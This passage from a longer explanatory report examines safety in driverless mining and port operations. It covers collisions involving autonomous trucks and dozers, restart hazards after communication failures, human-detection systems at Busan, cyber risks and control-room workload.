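A driver was coming the other way in a water cart, a tanker that sprays roads to keep down dust. The driver did not know the truck was going to turn and, on seeing that it was, tried to steer clear, but the vehicles collided. The driver had minor injuries and the truck was badly damaged.

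The truck had detected the cart in its assigned path but, at about 40 km/h, could not respond in time to prevent the collision. The timing may have had more to do with the turn than with the sensors, because an oncoming vehicle in its own lane is normal traffic and becomes an obstacle only when the truck's path crosses that lane. If the cart was also travelling at 40 km/h, the gap was closing at about 22 metres a second.

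The cart also had a display that could show the truck's path, but the driver was not fully aware of that path, which WorkSafe WA lists among the contributory causes. A driver on a dark haul road has to watch the road and can easily miss a path on a screen if nothing outside suggests a junction. A sign would have given the driver warning of turning trucks before this one arrived.

WorkSafe WA also found that the mine had inadequate procedures for planning and assigning roads in the control system. The mine had released the loop for use before marking it on the ground or telling drivers what it was for. The truck followed a valid route, and the incident could have happened even if the traffic controller was working perfectly, because it did not control the cart.

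### Changing the map and the ground together

The site map and the ground must change together, and in practice one has to change slightly before the other. The safe order depends on which change could surprise someone. For a new junction, it would be:

1. Put up the signs and markings.
2. Tell the drivers who use the road.
3. Have someone at the site confirm that both are done.
4. Release the junction in the software.

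To remove the junction, the mine should reverse the order by first withdrawing it from the software, then waiting until no truck still has permission to use it, and finally taking down the signs. The signs therefore always show every turn that a driverless truck might make. They may briefly also show a turn that no truck will make, but this only delays drivers slightly, whereas a missing sign can cause a collision.

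Before a road crew goes in, the control room closes the area on the map and checks that the trucks have left. When the work is finished, everyone leaves before the road reopens in the software.

The Department of Mines and Petroleum lists "failure to convert virtual intersection to actual on the ground" among scenarios mines should consider. It also wants mines to approve system changes before making them, keep a log, test the result, and check the system's data against surveys. Mines should take particular care to record changes to a work area before switching it between human-driven and driverless operation.

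These checks take time, and loading areas change constantly. At night, with an excavator waiting, staff may think a new turning loop is too minor to need a form and signs. A mine could make the check harder to skip by programming the software to keep a new road closed until someone at the site confirms that the markings are in place. It would also need signs that a crew can move in a few minutes, or staff will be tempted to confirm markings that nobody has put up.

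Another solution is to automate the water cart. According to Canadian Mining Journal's *Mining giant Komatsu reaches 1,000th autonomous haul truck*, Komatsu is extending its automation to water trucks, partly to reduce interactions with human-driven equipment. A driverless cart would have followed the same map as the haul truck and needed permission to cross the truck's path. The mine would still have to keep its markings up to date for graders, service vehicles and supervisors.

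### The dozer and the excavator at Wilpinjong

The 2019 collision at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales happened inside a correctly mapped zone. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) gives an unusually full account because the investigation was meant to find causes, not evidence for a prosecution.

The mine used large bulldozers to push away the rock above the coal. An operator in a trailer made the first push of each job by remote control. The dozer then repeated the push on its own, up to 12 times before the operator had to reconnect. One operator could run four dozers, though only three were working that day. The dozers worked in a zone 300 metres long and 135 metres wide, which the mine had divided into 30 parallel strips called slots, each about 10 metres wide if they were equal.

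An excavator with a driver worked in the same zone, clearing loose rock from the cliff behind the slots. The mine's rules forbade it to enter a slot where a dozer was active. Two electronic boundaries surrounded the zone. The outer one sounded an alarm when a vehicle with the right equipment crossed it, and the inner one stopped any dozer that tried to leave. The excavator stayed inside both boundaries all shift, so neither could keep it and the dozers apart.

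On 27 May, the excavator's driver started the shift behind a visible windrow. At about 10.30 am, a supervisor sent the excavator to the top of the cliff to build a safety bank. After a meal break, the driver talked about the rest of the shift with the trainee running the dozers and the trainee's instructor. They did not discuss where each dozer was working, and the driver believed that all three dozers had moved to the southern end.

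One dozer was still in slot 16, further north. At 1.30 pm, the excavator began working southwards between the cliff and the windrow, facing the cliff. About ten minutes later it passed the end of the windrow and entered slot 16 as the dozer was reversing towards it. The trainee was looking at the camera views of another dozer, which had stopped pushing about 50 metres away.

The dozer shoved the 120-tonne excavator about 1.5 metres sideways into the foot of the cliff. It kept driving towards its programmed position and hit the excavator several more times. The excavator's driver tried to radio the control trailer, but other people were using the channel. The dozer's software did not detect that it had hit a vehicle. It stopped the dozer after about 14 seconds, when it detected that the tracks had been slipping for five seconds.

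The driver was unhurt but could have been killed. The excavator's cab was at about the same height as the steel ripper assembly on the back of the dozer. The mine had previously used larger excavators for this work but considered them less efficient.

Several defences were missing that day, and the mine replaced or strengthened them afterwards:

| Defence | On the day | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
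| Physical barrier | Windrow missing behind slot 16, and inspections had not found the gap | Windrows no longer needed inside the zone |
| Position of the excavator | One tracking system never fitted, the other out of use because of a broken sensor | Precise satellite tracking, visible to the dozers' control system |
| Automatic stop | None for the excavator | Alert at 25 metres and stop at 20 metres from the excavator's centre |
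| Manual stop | Radio call to the trailer | Portable device that stops every dozer within 400 metres |
| Distance rule | Stay out of active slots | Stay at least two slots away from an active one |
| View of the whole zone | Overhead camera not reset, and its picture shared a screen with other software | Camera picture on its own screen |

The new controls include a portable stop device, which everyone who enters the zone must carry, and an automatic stop. The portable device works across the whole zone, even from a corner. But the excavator was facing away from the dozer, and a driver who has not seen the danger cannot press a button in time, so the automatic stop covers this case. It also operates if the excavator enters an active slot, and it works whether the dozer is running by itself or by remote control.

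These changes still give a worker on foot no automatic protection, because the 20-metre boundary surrounds the excavator. The boundary also depends on the kind of tracking system that had failed on the day of the collision, when the mine let the excavator work without it. The mine therefore added the tracking and stop systems to the checks that control-room staff complete before work starts. A windrow does not need a working receiver, so there is a case for keeping it as well, although the investigators called it an unreliable barrier because the dozers moved so often.

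The mine's risk assessment had listed automatic collision avoidance before the accident, but the mine decided that it was not reasonably practicable. It installed such a system after the collision. Between 2015 and 2018, the mine had also gone from one semi-autonomous dozer to four without considering whether the larger fleet needed more controls. The NSW Resources Regulator argues that mines should ask "why not?" when considering an extra control, instead of asking why they need it.

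### The dispute at Escondida

Companies and workers can disagree about whether a site has separated people from machines. In July 2025, BHP announced that the northern pit of its Escondida copper mine in Chile had completed its change to driverless trucks and drills. A union at the mine responded in late August by warning that a driverless truck had hit a shovel on 25 August and that another had overturned the week before (Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues, *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*, Reuters, 2025). The union did not report any injuries.

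BHP replied that it had "totally eliminated" people's exposure when material is moved in the open pit, and that it had trained more than 4,800 workers in its automation process. It said one of the incidents had happened in March. It also said that no people had been exposed in the other, the collision with the shovel, and that an internal investigation was still under way.

The head of the union, Patricio Tapia, told Reuters that workers no longer operate the trucks but still do other jobs in the area, such as maintaining the roads. BHP's phrase "totally eliminated" could still be accurate if the mine stops or diverts the trucks whenever a road crew is working, because the crew would be in the area but not exposed to moving material. It is too strong if graders and trucks share a road, even with transmitters and safety bubbles. In that case, BHP has removed the risk to truck drivers and reduced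 the risk to road workers by an amount it has not stated.

Neither the union nor BHP is neutral. The union has often criticised BHP and has gone on strike during contract negotiations, and BHP had announced the completed rollout only weeks before. Records of who was inside the zone while trucks were running would be better evidence than either side's statement, and would also show whether BHP counts a person in the cab of a shovel as exposed.

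### Separate terminals and mixed traffic

Ports have the same choice between keeping people out and managing their presence. In a fully separated terminal, anyone who needs to enter the fenced area waits until the control room has closed part of it. The system can stop whenever it detects a person. Work is lost each time someone enters, and the risk is greatest at the boundary, where mechanics go in and lashing crews work beside the traffic.

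In mixed traffic, a driverless truck would hardly move if it stopped for every driven truck it detected, so it has to predict which ones will cross its path. Fences and entry permits still keep the public out of the port, but they no longer separate its staff from the driverless fleet. Keeping the two apart depends much more on road markings, traffic rules and the truck's sensors.

FleetPoint reports that each driverless truck at Felixstowe has a 128-beam laser scanner and several high-definition cameras. The port's chief executive says the port has deployed the trucks safely at scale, but the announcement includes no collision figures or total distance driven.

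Hong Kong has started on a smaller scale. The Standard reports that six driverless trucks began working alongside conventional vehicles between Terminals 4 and 6 at Kwai Tsing, after trials that started in mid-2023. About 90 per cent of the trucks still have drivers. The driverless ones slow down or stop for obstacles. They have displays for communicating with staff, and emergency stop rods, presumably so that someone on the ground can halt them. The port's owner plans to raise their share gradually at other terminals, depending on how they perform, and has set no target.

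Introducing driverless trucks gradually gives staff time to learn from the first few, but it may make traffic harder to manage before it gets easier. In a terminal with six driverless and 54 driven trucks, there are 6 × 54 = 324 possible pairs of one driverless and one driven truck. With 30 of each there are 900, and with 60 driverless trucks there are none. These counts are only a rough guide, because many trucks never meet. Still, a good record with six driverless trucks does not show that the same arrangement will be safe with 30.

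Terminals can partly control drivers through the software. PEMA describes a system for straddle carriers, tall machines that lift a container between their legs. When a crane's load is over a lane, traffic lights close that lane and the two beside it to straddle carriers. When a carrier is in a lane, the system stops the crane from working in that lane or the two beside it. This keeps machines away from hanging loads if drivers obey the lights. It does not control people on foot, who are the reason for a newer system in South Korea.

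### Busan's camera system

The port of Busan opened South Korea's first fully automated terminal in 2024, according to Chambers' *Shipping 2025* (2025), but people still drive the straddle carriers at the port's Terminal 5. Lashing crews and cargo checkers work on the same ground beneath the quay cranes. Container News' *CyberLogitec and BNCT to launch AI safety system at Busan New Port* (2026) reports that Terminal 5 decided to install a new AI safety system after accidents at Korean and foreign terminals. The system officially started on 16 September 2026, according to PortNews (2026).

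The system has 28 cameras on 14 cranes. AI software finds workers in the pictures and calculates their positions from the crane's location and the camera's angle, so the workers do not need tags. About 70 machines carry precise satellite receivers. The system puts workers and machines on one map and measures the distances between them.

Distance alone would produce too many alarms, because someone working safely in the next lane may be only a few metres from a passing carrier. CyberLogitec, which built the system, therefore divided the ground into lanes and safety zones. For each carrier, the software follows this sequence:

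1. Find the carrier's lane. If the carrier is crossing a safety zone, make no assessment.
2. Find the lane or safety zone of each worker.
3. If the carrier and the worker are in different places, give no alert, however close they are.
4. If they share a lane, measure the distance and give a caution at 15 metres, a warning at 10 and a danger alert at 5.

Bars on the driver's screen show whether the worker is in front, behind, to the left or to the right. The control room also receives the alert.

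The rules reduce false alarms but leave gaps. As CyberLogitec describes them, a carrier that crosses a safety zone triggers no alert even if a worker is standing in that zone. A worker at the edge of a lane also gets no protection until they step into it, which could be directly in front of a carrier. The software assigns each worker to only one place, although a person can straddle a line.

CyberLogitec reports an accuracy of under 3 centimetres for machines and under 20 centimetres for workers in tests at the terminal. LG Uplus, which supplies the satellite corrections, had earlier achieved 1 to 2 centimetres for straddle carriers in a demonstration, according to Digital Today's *LG Uplus builds AI safety control system at Busan New Port*. These figures measure how accurately the system locates people and machines it has detected, not how often the cameras miss a worker completely, for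 example behind a container or in heavy rain. The rate of missed workers matters more, since an error of 20 centimetres makes little difference to a 15-metre warning. CyberLogitec acknowledges that detection limits the reliability of the whole system, but gives no detection rate.

Even when the system detects a person perfectly, it only warns the driver, who has to notice the warning, believe it and brake. At 20 km/h, a carrier covers 5 metres in less than a second. With good grip and a driver who responds in one second, it needs about 9 metres to stop, so the driver has room to stop after the caution at 15 metres but not after the danger alert at 5 metres. If a worker steps into the lane 5 metres ahead, the driver's first warning is the danger alert. The worker carries no device and, as CyberLogitec describes the system, gets no alert from it.

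PEMA recommends a controlled stop for all large equipment. Busan's map could in principle trigger one, and a driverless carrier would need this because it has no driver to warn. But the false alarms that CyberLogitec worked to suppress would then stop machines on the quay, and a terminal under pressure to finish loading or unloading a ship might respond by making the system less sensitive.

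## What happens when communications fail or systems are attacked

A driverless truck can brake for an obstacle without outside help, but most of its other work depends on a radio network, a positioning system and a central server. When one of these fails, the truck usually stops. People nearby are often in more danger later, when the fault clears and the truck can move again.

### Losing the link, the position or the server

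A truck without a radio link can't receive new road reservations, notices of closed roads or the positions of vehicles with human drivers. It still has its brakes, its sensors and the stretch of road it last reserved. Radio links often drop single messages, so designers normally let the truck keep driving for a set period before it treats the link as lost.

That period is a compromise. At 40 km/h, a truck travels 22 metres in two seconds and needs another 24 metres to stop on a dry, level road. If it enters a 50-metre gap in coverage with a two-second limit, it stops after 46 metres, still inside the gap, where it cannot receive instructions. With a five-second limit, it would leave the gap before the limit expired, but it would need at least 80 metres of reserved road and would travel for several seconds on old information about where people are.

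A truck that loses its position can still receive commands but can't tell exactly where it is on the road. Dead reckoning helps for a short distance. If the estimate drifts by 2 per cent of the distance travelled, the truck is 1 metre out after 50 metres and 4 metres out after 200, which could put it partly in the oncoming lane. A terminal truck that also matches laser scans to fixed structures can safely go further than one that relies on satellites and wheel counters.

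A server failure affects the whole fleet. Even trucks that are working and in radio contact receive no new jobs or road reservations, so each drives to the end of the stretch already reserved for it and stops. When the server restarts, it may load a record of the site from before the failure. A grader that has moved since then would appear in the wrong place until it reports its position again.

Stopping is usually the right response to all three failures, since a stationary truck can't run into anyone. The exceptions mostly involve slopes and slippery roads. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) describes an empty truck that lost traction at 47 km/h on a curved ramp, probably because a water cart had overwatered it. The truck braked and slowed to 9 km/h while staying in its lane. It then left its programmed path, so the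 system braked hard, and the truck slid sideways into a windrow. An engineering analysis found that the truck had operated as designed. The researchers suggest that emergency braking may not be the best response to a slide. A lost link on the same ramp could trigger braking at an equally bad moment.

A stopped truck can also block the only ramp out of a pit, even to an ambulance. The Department of Mines and Petroleum suggests that mines consider restricted modes of operation after some non-critical faults. Such a mode might let a truck move slowly to a wider place before it stops, if it still has a valid reservation and a reliable position.

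A stopped vehicle can also start moving again. In November 2018, a connector separated on a BHP ore train with a driver on board in Western Australia, cutting communications between the leading locomotive and wagons further back. The emergency brakes stopped the train on a downhill slope. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Ore train runaway and derailment highlights the importance of change management* reports that the lost link also started a 60-minute shutdown timer in the brake system holding the train. The train later ran away, and BHP deliberately derailed it. The accident destroyed two locomotives, 245 ore cars and 2 kilometres of track.

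### Paused, suspended and isolated

From the ground, a truck that is about to move can look the same as one that a mechanic has locked out. The names vary between suppliers, but three states matter to anyone who has to walk up to one:

| State | What keeps the truck still | What lets it move again | What a person can safely do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused, or in exception mode | A condition such as a nearby vehicle or a lost link | The condition clears | Stay away |
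| Suspended | A deliberate command that blocks driverless operation | Someone deliberately lifts the command | Approach and board, if site rules allow it |
| Isolated | A person has cut off and locked out the truck's energy | That person removes the lock and restores the energy | Work on the machine |

Suspension depends on software and brakes working properly, so it doesn't sufficiently protect a mechanic who has to reach between moving parts. Isolation takes longer, and someone has to get to the truck first. In a recovery, the control room therefore normally suspends the truck, and the person who arrives then isolates it if the job requires it.

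Under Caterpillar's instructions for its emergency stop, *Autonomous Stop (A-Stop) System for Autonomous Hauling* (2012), each person in the zone carries a transmitter that can halt every driverless truck within about 300 metres. The transmitter uses a separate radio channel, so it works even when the fleet-management software can't reach the trucks. A truck records which transmitters have stopped it and stays put until each of them has sent a "clear" signal. It doesn't then resume its old task, so a controller has to assign a new one.

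The document is from 2012, so current products may differ. The design protects only people who press the button. If two workers are beside a truck and only one presses the button to stop it, that worker's "clear" signal makes the truck available again, even if the other is still there.

### Two trucks that had not lost contact

The best-documented restart incident happened at a Western Australian mine on 29 December 2019, a date that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues take from the regulator's incident summaries. The fullest account is DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from the department that then regulated the state's mines. It gives no clock times, but it does give the sequence:

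1. A trailer that provided wireless coverage for the haulage system failed, and coverage shrank.
2. Some vehicles in the area lost contact. The system kept safety bubbles around the driven ones.
3. Two driverless haul trucks stopped. Staff believed that they had lost contact too, but both were still connected. They had stopped for the other vehicles' bubbles and were in exception mode.
4. Two operators set out to recover the trucks by hand.
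5. Because staff believed that none of the driverless trucks could resume, they received instructions to deactivate the vehicles in the area.
6. While the operators were moving to board, someone deactivated the last vehicle that had lost contact. Its bubble disappeared, and with it the trucks' reason to stay still.
7. The trucks went back to their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward.
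8. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other moved aside as the second truck drove past.

The regulator's earlier summary, which Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote, differs slightly. It describes the first operator as already entering the cab when the truck moved, and it repeats the mistaken belief that the trucks had lost communication. In both versions, the operators had only seconds to react.

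After the trailer failed, no other component had to malfunction. The bubbles held the trucks back as intended, and the trucks resumed as intended once the road appeared clear. Deactivating the last vehicle in effect started two haul trucks, though whoever did it probably thought they were tidying up after the outage.

DMIRS lists several missed chances to prevent this. The trucks had lights that showed their mode, but the operators did not notice them. Earlier communication faults may have made staff less wary, and the network had little backup. Staff could override functions designed as critical safety controls. The trucks did not detect people about to board. Sensors aimed along the road may not reliably detect someone at the foot of the ladder.

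A better radio network would have prevented this outage but not the confusion, because trucks also stop for nearby vehicles when the network is working. The operators should not have approached until someone had suspended those two trucks by number and confirmed it to them.

### The excavator at Goonyella

A similar sequence ended in a collision at Goonyella, a coal mine run by BHP Mitsubishi Alliance in Queensland, most likely in August 2023. The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Incident periodical*, published in October 2023 with figures for August, describes the collision without naming the mine or giving a date. *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, in the trade magazine Australia's Mining Monthly, names Goonyella and places the collision in "August last year".

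The driverless circuit lost communications while a truck was in position to reverse under an excavator. The excavator's operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. As the operator was returning, communications came back and the truck began to reverse. The operator could not move the excavator's boom away in time, and the truck damaged the cylinder that moves the outer part of the arm. Nobody was hurt.

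Leaving the cab was natural during a stoppage of unknown length. Before the outage, the truck's instruction to reverse was valid because the truck was waiting for a place under the bucket and the operator had marked that place. By the time the link returned, the instruction no longer matched the situation at the digging face.

The inspectorate's chief inspector of coal mines, Jacques le Roux, told Australia's Mining Monthly that the equipment had no defects. Jason Hill, a safety representative of the Mining and Energy Union, called the incident a failure in safety systems. Both can be right if "safety systems" include the restart procedure, since every machine can meet its specification even if a mine has no rule about who must be in their seat before the trucks move.

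### What is known about the Fortescue contact

A collision at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron ore mine in Western Australia may be another example, but the public evidence is much weaker. Fortescue said, in a Reuters report by Melanie Burton, that a driverless truck made contact with a parked one at slow speed on 11 February 2019. The company said no driven vehicles or people were involved, and its chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, said the contact was "not the result of any failure of the autonomous system".

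*The West Australian*, which cited no sources according to Burton, reported that the truck had backed into the other one. AMSJ's *Autonomous truck incident FMG*, which drew on the newspaper, added that the incident was believed to have followed a loss of Wi-Fi coverage. Mining.com's *Not so autonomous* stated in its headline that an outage had caused the crash, but its text used the weaker "it's believed". The three articles are not independent confirmations, and Fortescue declined to comment directly on the newspaper's report.

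The regulator's short summary, quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, confirms that the truck reversed into a parked one but does not mention the network. According to a more detailed press account that the researchers also quote, the truck stopped when it lost contact. When coverage returned, it detected the parked truck behind it and stayed still, but then reversed. The researchers conclude that some kind of communications failure appears to have been involved.

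If that account is right, the outage only partly explains what happened. The truck had already detected the obstacle, so something must have released the truck afterwards, and the passage does not identify what. Someone may have cleared the warning by mistake. This is a guess, but it would fit both the press account and Gaines's denial. According to ATN, the regulator was still discussing the investigation's results with Fortescue in March 2019.

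### Why clearing a fault can start a truck

The trucks in report 286 and at Goonyella were following the same simple logic. A driverless truck with a job moves when all of its conditions hold:

move = job AND link AND position AND clear road

When any condition a truck needs to move fails, the truck stops, but its job stays in memory. The truck starts again as soon as the last missing condition is restored. In report 286, the missing condition was a clear road, which a staff member restored by deactivating a vehicle. At Goonyella, it was the communications link, and the truck restarted when the link came back, although nobody near the truck had decided that it should move.

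The usual engineering remedy is a latch, an extra condition that switches off when a fault occurs and that only a person can switch back on:

move = job AND link AND position AND clear road AND release

A latched stop holds a truck until a controller releases it. A mine can't latch every stop, because trucks pause for graders and at junctions throughout the shift, and a controller who had to release each one would soon do it without checking. Latching makes sense after an unusual event, such as a lost communications link, a lost position, a server restart or a manual override.

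A latch triggered when a truck loses its own link would have kept the truck at Goonyella stopped, but not the two in report 286. Those two never lost contact, and the software treated their pause as ordinary traffic. After an outage, the latch therefore has to cover every driverless machine in the affected area, regardless of why it stopped.

### Restarting with positive confirmation

The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate asks mines whether an alarm sounds before a restart, and whether controllers must first speak to the operators on the circuit. It also asks about rules for leaving a machine during an outage, and whether an excavator could detect that its operator is not in the seat. DMIRS wants mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make those states recognisable in the field. A restart procedure that combines these points could run as follows:

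1. **Hold the area.** The control room suspends every driverless machine in and around the outage, including those that the screen shows as connected. If a command can't reach a truck, the control room treats it as able to move.
2. **Find everyone.** A controller calls each person and each driven vehicle in the area by voice, on a channel that doesn't depend on the failed equipment. No answer means no restart.
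3. **Control the recovery.** Nobody approaches a truck until a controller has confirmed by its number that it is suspended, and its lights show the same. If the command can't get through, a stop on a separate channel can hold the truck.
4. **Repair and wait.** Returning coverage changes nothing by itself. Staff check that the link is stable before they go further.
5. **Correct the records.** The control room compares the positions in the software with what people report from the ground, particularly for vehicles that someone has moved by hand. Only then may it remove a vehicle or its bubble.
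6. **Cancel old jobs.** Each truck receives a new one that fits the present situation.
7. **Confirm and release.** Each excavator operator confirms being in the cab and ready, and anyone on foot confirms being clear. The controller announces the restart and releases the trucks one at a time.

The horn probably prevented an injury in report 286, but it sounds only after the last step, when the system has already made its decision. People who haven't heard it, or are halfway up a ladder, can't refuse the decision.

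A careful restart reduces production. In Escondida's driverless zone, releasing the 33 trucks at one a minute would lose roughly 4,000 tonnes, or a little over 1 per cent of the day's output. A mine can accept that loss once a month. A reliable network matters for safety partly because it keeps these restarts rare. If the network fails every shift, supervisors will look for shortcuts, and staff will get used to outages that turn out to be harmless.

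### Lost service and false information

An attack on a terminal or mine can cut off a service that the machines need or feed them false information. Losing a service mostly leads to the standstills and restart hazards already described. If the machines receive false information, they may keep running but do the wrong thing.

Cyberattacks have disrupted container ports. In July 2023, ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays, disabled the shared terminal operating system at Nagoya in Japan and stopped container handling for more than two days. In November 2023, DP World Australia found an intruder in its network and disconnected from the internet. For about three days, road trucks could not collect or deliver containers at its terminals in four cities, although the terminals could still unload ships.

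In the Australian case, the company caused the stoppage itself by disconnecting as a defence against the intruder. This was probably sensible, because managers could not yet tell how far the intruder had got. A driverless site that does the same deliberately stops its own fleet, and then cannot be sure that the site map and job list it needs for the restart are trustworthy. Before following the restart steps above, staff would have to restore both from a copy made before the intrusion and check them against actual conditions on site.

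Satellite positioning can be jammed or spoofed. Jamming drowns out the signals, so a receiver loses its position and the truck can stop. Spoofing imitates the signals, so the receiver calculates a false position and may give no warning. Ships and aircraft have encountered both. Either could affect a driverless site, particularly a port near a conflict, and vehicles with human drivers would be as exposed as the driverless ones. If a grader has a safety bubble with a radius of 50 metres and a false signal shifts its reported position by 60 metres, the bubble no longer covers the grader.

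Comparing several sources of position catches crude false readings. If a truck travelling at 40 km/h appears to jump 30 metres in a second, software can reject the reading because the truck can only have moved about 11 metres. A false position that drifts by 10 centimetres a second would pass this test but be 6 metres off after a minute. Laser scans of fixed structures would expose the drift, but this is easier beside a quay crane than in a pit whose walls change every week.

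False commands given by mistake are better documented than those sent by attackers. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that in May 2018, staff at a Western Australian mine entered the wrong boundary for a driverless drill. The drill crossed a line of cones into an area where people were operating other drills. Workers called the control room, which stopped it about 15 metres from one of them. At another site, driverless trucks entered active work areas because people in light vehicles had forgotten to lock those areas in the system.

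An intruder who could change a boundary or unlock an area would produce the same truck movements as someone who did so by mistake, and nothing would cause the trucks' controllers to reject them. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues list a cyber-security breach among credible failures, though none of the haul truck incidents they describe was an attack. This is only mildly reassuring, because the state's summaries they used end in May 2021, and investigators could easily mistake a skilful alteration for a typing error unless the system records who changed what.

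The change log that the Department of Mines and Petroleum expects mines to keep could provide that record. The department's code of practice makes the system's builders responsible for communication security and expects the mine to audit the servers, radios and positioning equipment it supplies. This could leave a security gap where the two sets of equipment connect. The code also excludes remote operations centres, although a controller's account in a city office may be an easier target than a radio in the pit. The NSW Resources Regulator lists cybersecurity as a matter for mines' risk assessments but gives no detailed method.

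An independent emergency stop is useful against both kinds of attack. If a stop signal doesn't pass through the central server, a compromised server can't block it. The release command is also worth keeping off that server, since a latched stop gives little protection if an intruder can release it.

### Falling back on people

When the software is unavailable, staff can do the work by hand, but even recovering one truck this way is risky. In October 2018 a driverless truck stopped on a ramp at a Western Australian mine, and staff opened a single lane so that others could pass. A worker started the stopped truck and drove it up the ramp into the path of another. The system that broadcast the truck's position took time to start, and nothing in the cab showed the driver that it wasn't ready. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues note that the driver also couldn't see the second truck approaching from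 behind.

A driver who takes over a truck therefore has to wait until the control room confirms that the truck's position is visible to the other trucks. If the control room's system is down, the other driverless trucks have to stay suspended while anyone is driving in their area.

DMIRS suggests that mines consider moving stranded trucks by remote control, or with a "follow me" function, so that nobody has to board them. Remote control suits a truck stopped by a sensor problem, but in a network failure it helps only if it has a radio link that doesn't depend on that network.

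Running the whole operation by hand is much harder. With four rotating crews, a mine that kept 33 haul trucks running round the clock would need 132 drivers, not counting cover for leave and sickness. No company that automates its haulage keeps that many in reserve. During an outage, a mine with 10 per cent of its trucks driverless can keep running the other 90 per cent once it has secured the driverless ones, but at a mine with 90 per cent driverless, the same outage stops nearly everything.

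Manual driving skills disappear more slowly than driving jobs, so their loss can go unnoticed at first. Just after a conversion, many of the people on site used to drive the trucks. Ten years later, few may have driven a loaded truck down a wet ramp, which they might have to do without practice if an outage occurs during a storm. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues list the loss of manual skills among the failures that automation can introduce. Cabless trucks, like the hundred at Yimin, cannot be driven from a seat, so the mine needs a portable controller or a way to tow them.

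A port may lack information more than drivers. A crane operator can lift a container under manual control, but without the terminal operating system nobody can easily tell which of thousands of containers belong on the ship or hold dangerous goods. With a recent copy of the yard list and loading plans stored off the network, a terminal could finish handling an urgent ship, though slowly. The copy would go out of date with each move, so staff would have to write down every move and enter it into the system before the automated equipment restarted.

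For most highly automated sites, a realistic fallback is therefore to get people out safely, clear the trucks that block ramps, finish work that can't wait, and leave the rest until the system is running again. Even this requires enough qualified drivers on every shift and vehicles they can move. The Department of Mines and Petroleum expects emergency plans to cover isolating the autonomous area and shutting down its machines, and it wants mines to test the plans on paper and in drills with everyone on site. A drill would have to continue after the trucks have stopped to test the restart as well.

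## What control-room staff can see, decide and stop

A driverless fleet needs people even when nothing has failed. They set the software's goals and limits, check its plans, help machines that get stuck, and stop machines that are about to cause harm. The division of work below is typical, though job titles vary.

| Kind of oversight | At a terminal | At a mine | What they see | Time they have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
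| Setting goals and limits | Operations managers and engineers | Managers and mine planners | Forecasts, past results, risk assessments | Days to months, but minutes in a storm |
| Approving plans | Berth, stowage and yard planners | Mine planners, and "builders" who draw roads on the site map | The proposed plan on a screen | Minutes to hours |
| Handling exceptions | Remote crane and vehicle operators | Controllers, with help from crews in the pit | Fault messages, the map, camera pictures | Usually minutes, because the machine has stopped |
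| Stopping machines | Control-room staff and anyone with a stop button | The same | Whatever is in front of them, or a radio call | Seconds |

Setting a limit has the widest effect, because one limit can apply to every truck. It works only if someone foresees the problem and knows the conditions. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues point out that a controller cannot see the state of a road directly and depends on people in the pit to report it. The controller may be far from the pit. Evans reports in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* that Rio Tinto runs its trucks, like its trains, from Perth.

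Approval can improve a plan if the planner has time to check it and has information that the software lacks. At Qingdao, staff can move a ship in the berth agent's plan before issuing it. Nobody could check a mine's truck assignments this way. Sixty trucks with a 24-minute cycle make 150 round trips an hour, and each trip needs two assignments, one to a shovel and one to a dump. A controller would have 12 seconds for each decision and would soon accept them all.

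The controller's decision largely determines what happens next. A truck that needs help has usually stopped, so the controller has time to study the map and call someone nearby. The pressure to hurry comes from lost production, but a wrong decision can send the truck towards something it had correctly detected.

A stop command from the control room may come too late to prevent a collision. Suppose a grader driver sees a truck approaching and radios for help. If the call takes five seconds, the controller takes two to react and the command takes one to arrive, a truck at 40 km/h travels 89 metres before it brakes and another 13 before it stops on a dry, level road. The workers who called the control room about a drill in the wrong area had enough time because drills move slowly. Haul trucks are faster, so people near them need their own stop buttons and the trucks need working sensors.

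### How many trucks one operator can help

Suppose each of 60 trucks needs six minutes of an operator's help every ten hours. That makes 360 minutes of work in every 600, so one operator is busy 60 per cent of the time. If the calls come at random, a truck that needs help waits about four minutes on average for the operator to become free. With 80 trucks, the operator is busy nearly 80 per cent of the time and the average wait more than doubles, because more of the calls overlap.

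If a single fault stops all 60 trucks and each still needs six minutes of help, there are six hours of work to do at once. A mine that staffs for the average workload has only one operator, so the last truck waits almost six hours and the average wait is about three. Three operators could clear the queue in two hours.

One shared fault barely changes the operator's average load. Over a 30-day month, ordinary calls add up to 432 hours of work. The fault raises the total to 438 hours and the average load from 60 to 61 per cent. A manager who looked only at the monthly figure would see no reason to arrange extra help.

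Releasing every truck with one command would shorten the queue to minutes, but a mistake about where people are would then affect 60 trucks instead of one. In WorkSafe WA's report 286, a mistake about two trucks nearly injured two operators.

Real controllers also do much more than help stopped trucks, and an intervention rate doesn't count this other work. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote one controller who describes an average of 25 trucks per controller and calls the work "relentless". On the assumptions above, 25 trucks would take up only a quarter of the controller's time, but the same controller also mentions planning all the trucks' work. Other staff describe requests for site access that interrupt map-building, which needs long concentration.

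### What a takeover rate of 0.1 per cent means

In its 2022 article in Hellenic Shipping News, Huawei compares its remote takeover rate at Tianjin, less than 0.1 per cent, with about 5 to 6 per cent for "a regular autonomous driving solution". Since Huawei doesn't define the rate, the gap could mean very different things. For the port's 76 vehicles, if each worked around the clock and made four trips an hour, three of the possible meanings are:

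| Percentage of | Below 0.1% | 5 to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | At most 7 takeovers a day | About 365 to 440 takeovers a day |
| Working time | At most 1.8 hours of remote control a day | 91 to 109 hours of remote control a day |
| Vehicle faults | Fewer than 1 fault in 1,000 leads to a takeover | 1 fault in 17 to 20 leads to a takeover |

If the percentages refer to working time, the ordinary system would keep four or five operators busy day and night, while Huawei's would need less than five minutes of help an hour. If they refer to faults, they can't be used to estimate staffing, because the number of faults is unknown.

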